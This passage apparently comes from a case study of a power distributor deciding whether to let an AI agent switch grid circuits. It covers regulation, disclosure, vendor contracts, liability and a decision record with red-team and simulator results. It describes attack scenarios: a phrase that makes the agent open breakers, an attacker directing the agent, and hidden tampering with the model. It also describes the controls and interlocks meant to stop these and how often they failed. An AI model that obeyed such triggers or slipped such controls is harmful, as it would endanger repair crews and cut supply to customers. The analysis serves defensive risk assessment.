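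One argument for having a regulator approve such access is that a monopoly's customers have no other way to refuse the risk. A regulator can also see risks that no single company can. If ten distributors buy the same agent, each may stay within its own limit while one flaw threatens all ten networks. But the regulator would need staff who understand both switching and language models, and would have to review each new version of the model. Without that expertise, it would probably rely on the vendor's documents, and a distributor could then point to the approval whenever something went wrong.

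Disclosure is easier. If the distributor publishes its limit, the agent's tasks and every harmful command that takes effect, outsiders can object that the limit is too loose. A customer with a ventilator can ask for a battery, and the hospital can test its generators. But a notice on a website is not consent, and most customers could do nothing with the information. The distributor should leave out switch lists, network diagrams and the details of its controls, because these would help attackers.

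Distributors already choose contractors, protection settings and control software without asking each customer, and they know their networks better than any outsider. This is a persuasive argument for letting them decide when they would bear most of the harm from a mistake. It is weaker here, unless the law makes the distributor pay customers enough compensation to affect its decision, because the distributor keeps the savings on staff while customers lose power.

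One reasonable way to choose between these approaches is by the size of the worst outcome. If an agent only advises, the operator can decide alone, provided that it treats a tired engineer's approval as likely in its own hostile test. If an agent can cut off 4,000 customers for three hours, the operator should disclose the risk, notify the regulator, and make direct agreements with the people who depend most on their supply. Access that could black out all 400,000 customers should need a regulator's approval, because no single company should be able to impose that risk on a whole region.

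### What the supplier must promise

The director's decision applies to one version of the agent, but the vendor can change the agent afterward. CISA and its partners advise operators to negotiate contracts that specify how AI works inside a product and where its models run. They want vendors to report any sign that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action, as well as security flaws. They also want operators to be able to switch AI features off, and advise them to ask whether the product can work without a constant connection to the vendor.

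The distributor needs more specific terms:

- The vendor keeps the approved model available and unchanged until the authorisation expires.
- It gives 60 days' notice of any new version, and of any change to the instructions or tools it controls.
- It reports a fault or incident involving the same model within three days, even if the incident happened at another customer.
- It keeps its own records of each incident for two years and lets the distributor's investigators read them.

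These terms can conflict. If the vendor discovers a phrase that makes the agent open breakers and fixes the flaw in a new version, the distributor can either keep a model with a known flaw or accept one with no live record. It should immediately restrict the agent to giving advice again and, if possible, filter the phrase out of the inputs to both versions. It can then repeat the simulator tests on the new version, but the director has to decide whether to wait another year for a live record. The contract should not let the vendor force him to upgrade sooner.

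It is harder to settle who pays for a loss. Suppose the vendor caps its liability at one year's fee of £200,000, and a large outage costs customers £2 million. The vendor would cover a tenth of the loss, and the distributor or its customers would bear the rest. A vendor is unlikely to accept unlimited liability for every mistake, because it does not control the distributor's permissions or staffing.

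A fairer contract would make each side pay for harm caused by what it controls. The vendor would pay if the harm came from an unannounced change, a fault it knew about and did not report, or credentials stolen from its systems. The distributor would pay if it had granted overly broad permissions or understaffed the control room. The distributor would compensate customers first and then recover any share the vendor owed, so that customers did not have to wait for the two companies to settle who was liable. CISA and its partners recommend setting out responsibilities beforehand to avoid confusion over liability after an incident.

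Contracts and insurance do not make an outage less likely, and no payment makes up for the death of a crew member. A generous indemnity is therefore no reason to accept a higher risk threshold.

### The decision record

The record should be short enough for the next director to read in ten minutes, with the assurance case and test reports attached.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Supervised switching approved; the manager's request for free operation of all switches refused |
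| Scope | Irregular faults, one at a time, outside storms; the first 50 in three districts only |
| Excluded | The hospital's circuits, repair tags, protection settings, logs and the agent's own permissions |
| Limit | One harmful command a year takes effect; one crew death in 5,000 years; under hostile control, at most 12,000 customer-hours lost in an episode |
| Controls | Separate identity; ten-minute credentials, issued only after a breaker trips; one command a minute; both interlocks; an engineer who telephones the crews and approves each plan |
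| Evidence | Harmful proposals in 12 of 1,800 simulated faults and 1 of 300 live ones; the interlock allowed 9 of 100 harmful commands; no repair-tag failures in 15,000 attempts; no forbidden command in 20 days of red-team attack; no missed crew in 200 telephone drills |
| Failed tests | Storms: 7 harmful proposals in 600 faults, against a pass mark of 4. Engineer's judgement: 11 harmful plans approved, against a pass mark of 4 |
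| Open doubts | Realism of the simulator; crews missing from the dispatch list; hidden tampering with the model |
| Departure from advice | Six agencies advise low-risk tasks only. Reason: no fixed program handles these faults, and the worst hostile episode resembles a bad cable fault |
| Withdrawal | Return to advising after three harmful proposals in a month, a monitoring failure or an unapproved change; full disconnection if someone else may be directing the agent |
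| People informed | Regulator, hospital, repair crews, and customers on ventilators, who have received three-hour batteries |
| Signatory | The director of network operations, by name, after hearing the head of safety |
| Dates | Signed 1 February 2028; expires 31 January 2029, or earlier if the model, the tools or the director changes |

The director refused free operation because an attacker with access to every switch could cause 4.8 million customer-hours of lost service in one episode. He approved the narrower agent only with supervision because the risk to crews would be 50 times the limit without the telephone calls.

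Supervision and the ban on acting in storms make the agent much less useful. Suppose the calls and the approval take three minutes, so that supply returns after eight minutes instead of five, and that a third of irregular faults happen in storms. Compared with an agent that only advises, it then saves about 47,000 customer-hours a year instead of 100,000. The smaller saving is still nearly four times the loss from the worst hostile episode, so the access is worth granting, but it no longer helps in storms, when the manager most wanted it.

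The decision depends most on how often crews forget their tags. If later inspections found a rate above about one in 750, the calls would no longer keep the risk to crews within the limit. The agent would then have to stop closing switches and go back to advising, because it cannot restore supply without closing them. If an electronic lock stopped crews from starting work without a tag and brought the rate down to one in 50,000, the agent would barely meet the limit without the calls. The director could then consider letting it switch unsupervised, but only around the current fault, because better tagging would not limit an attacker with access to every switch.
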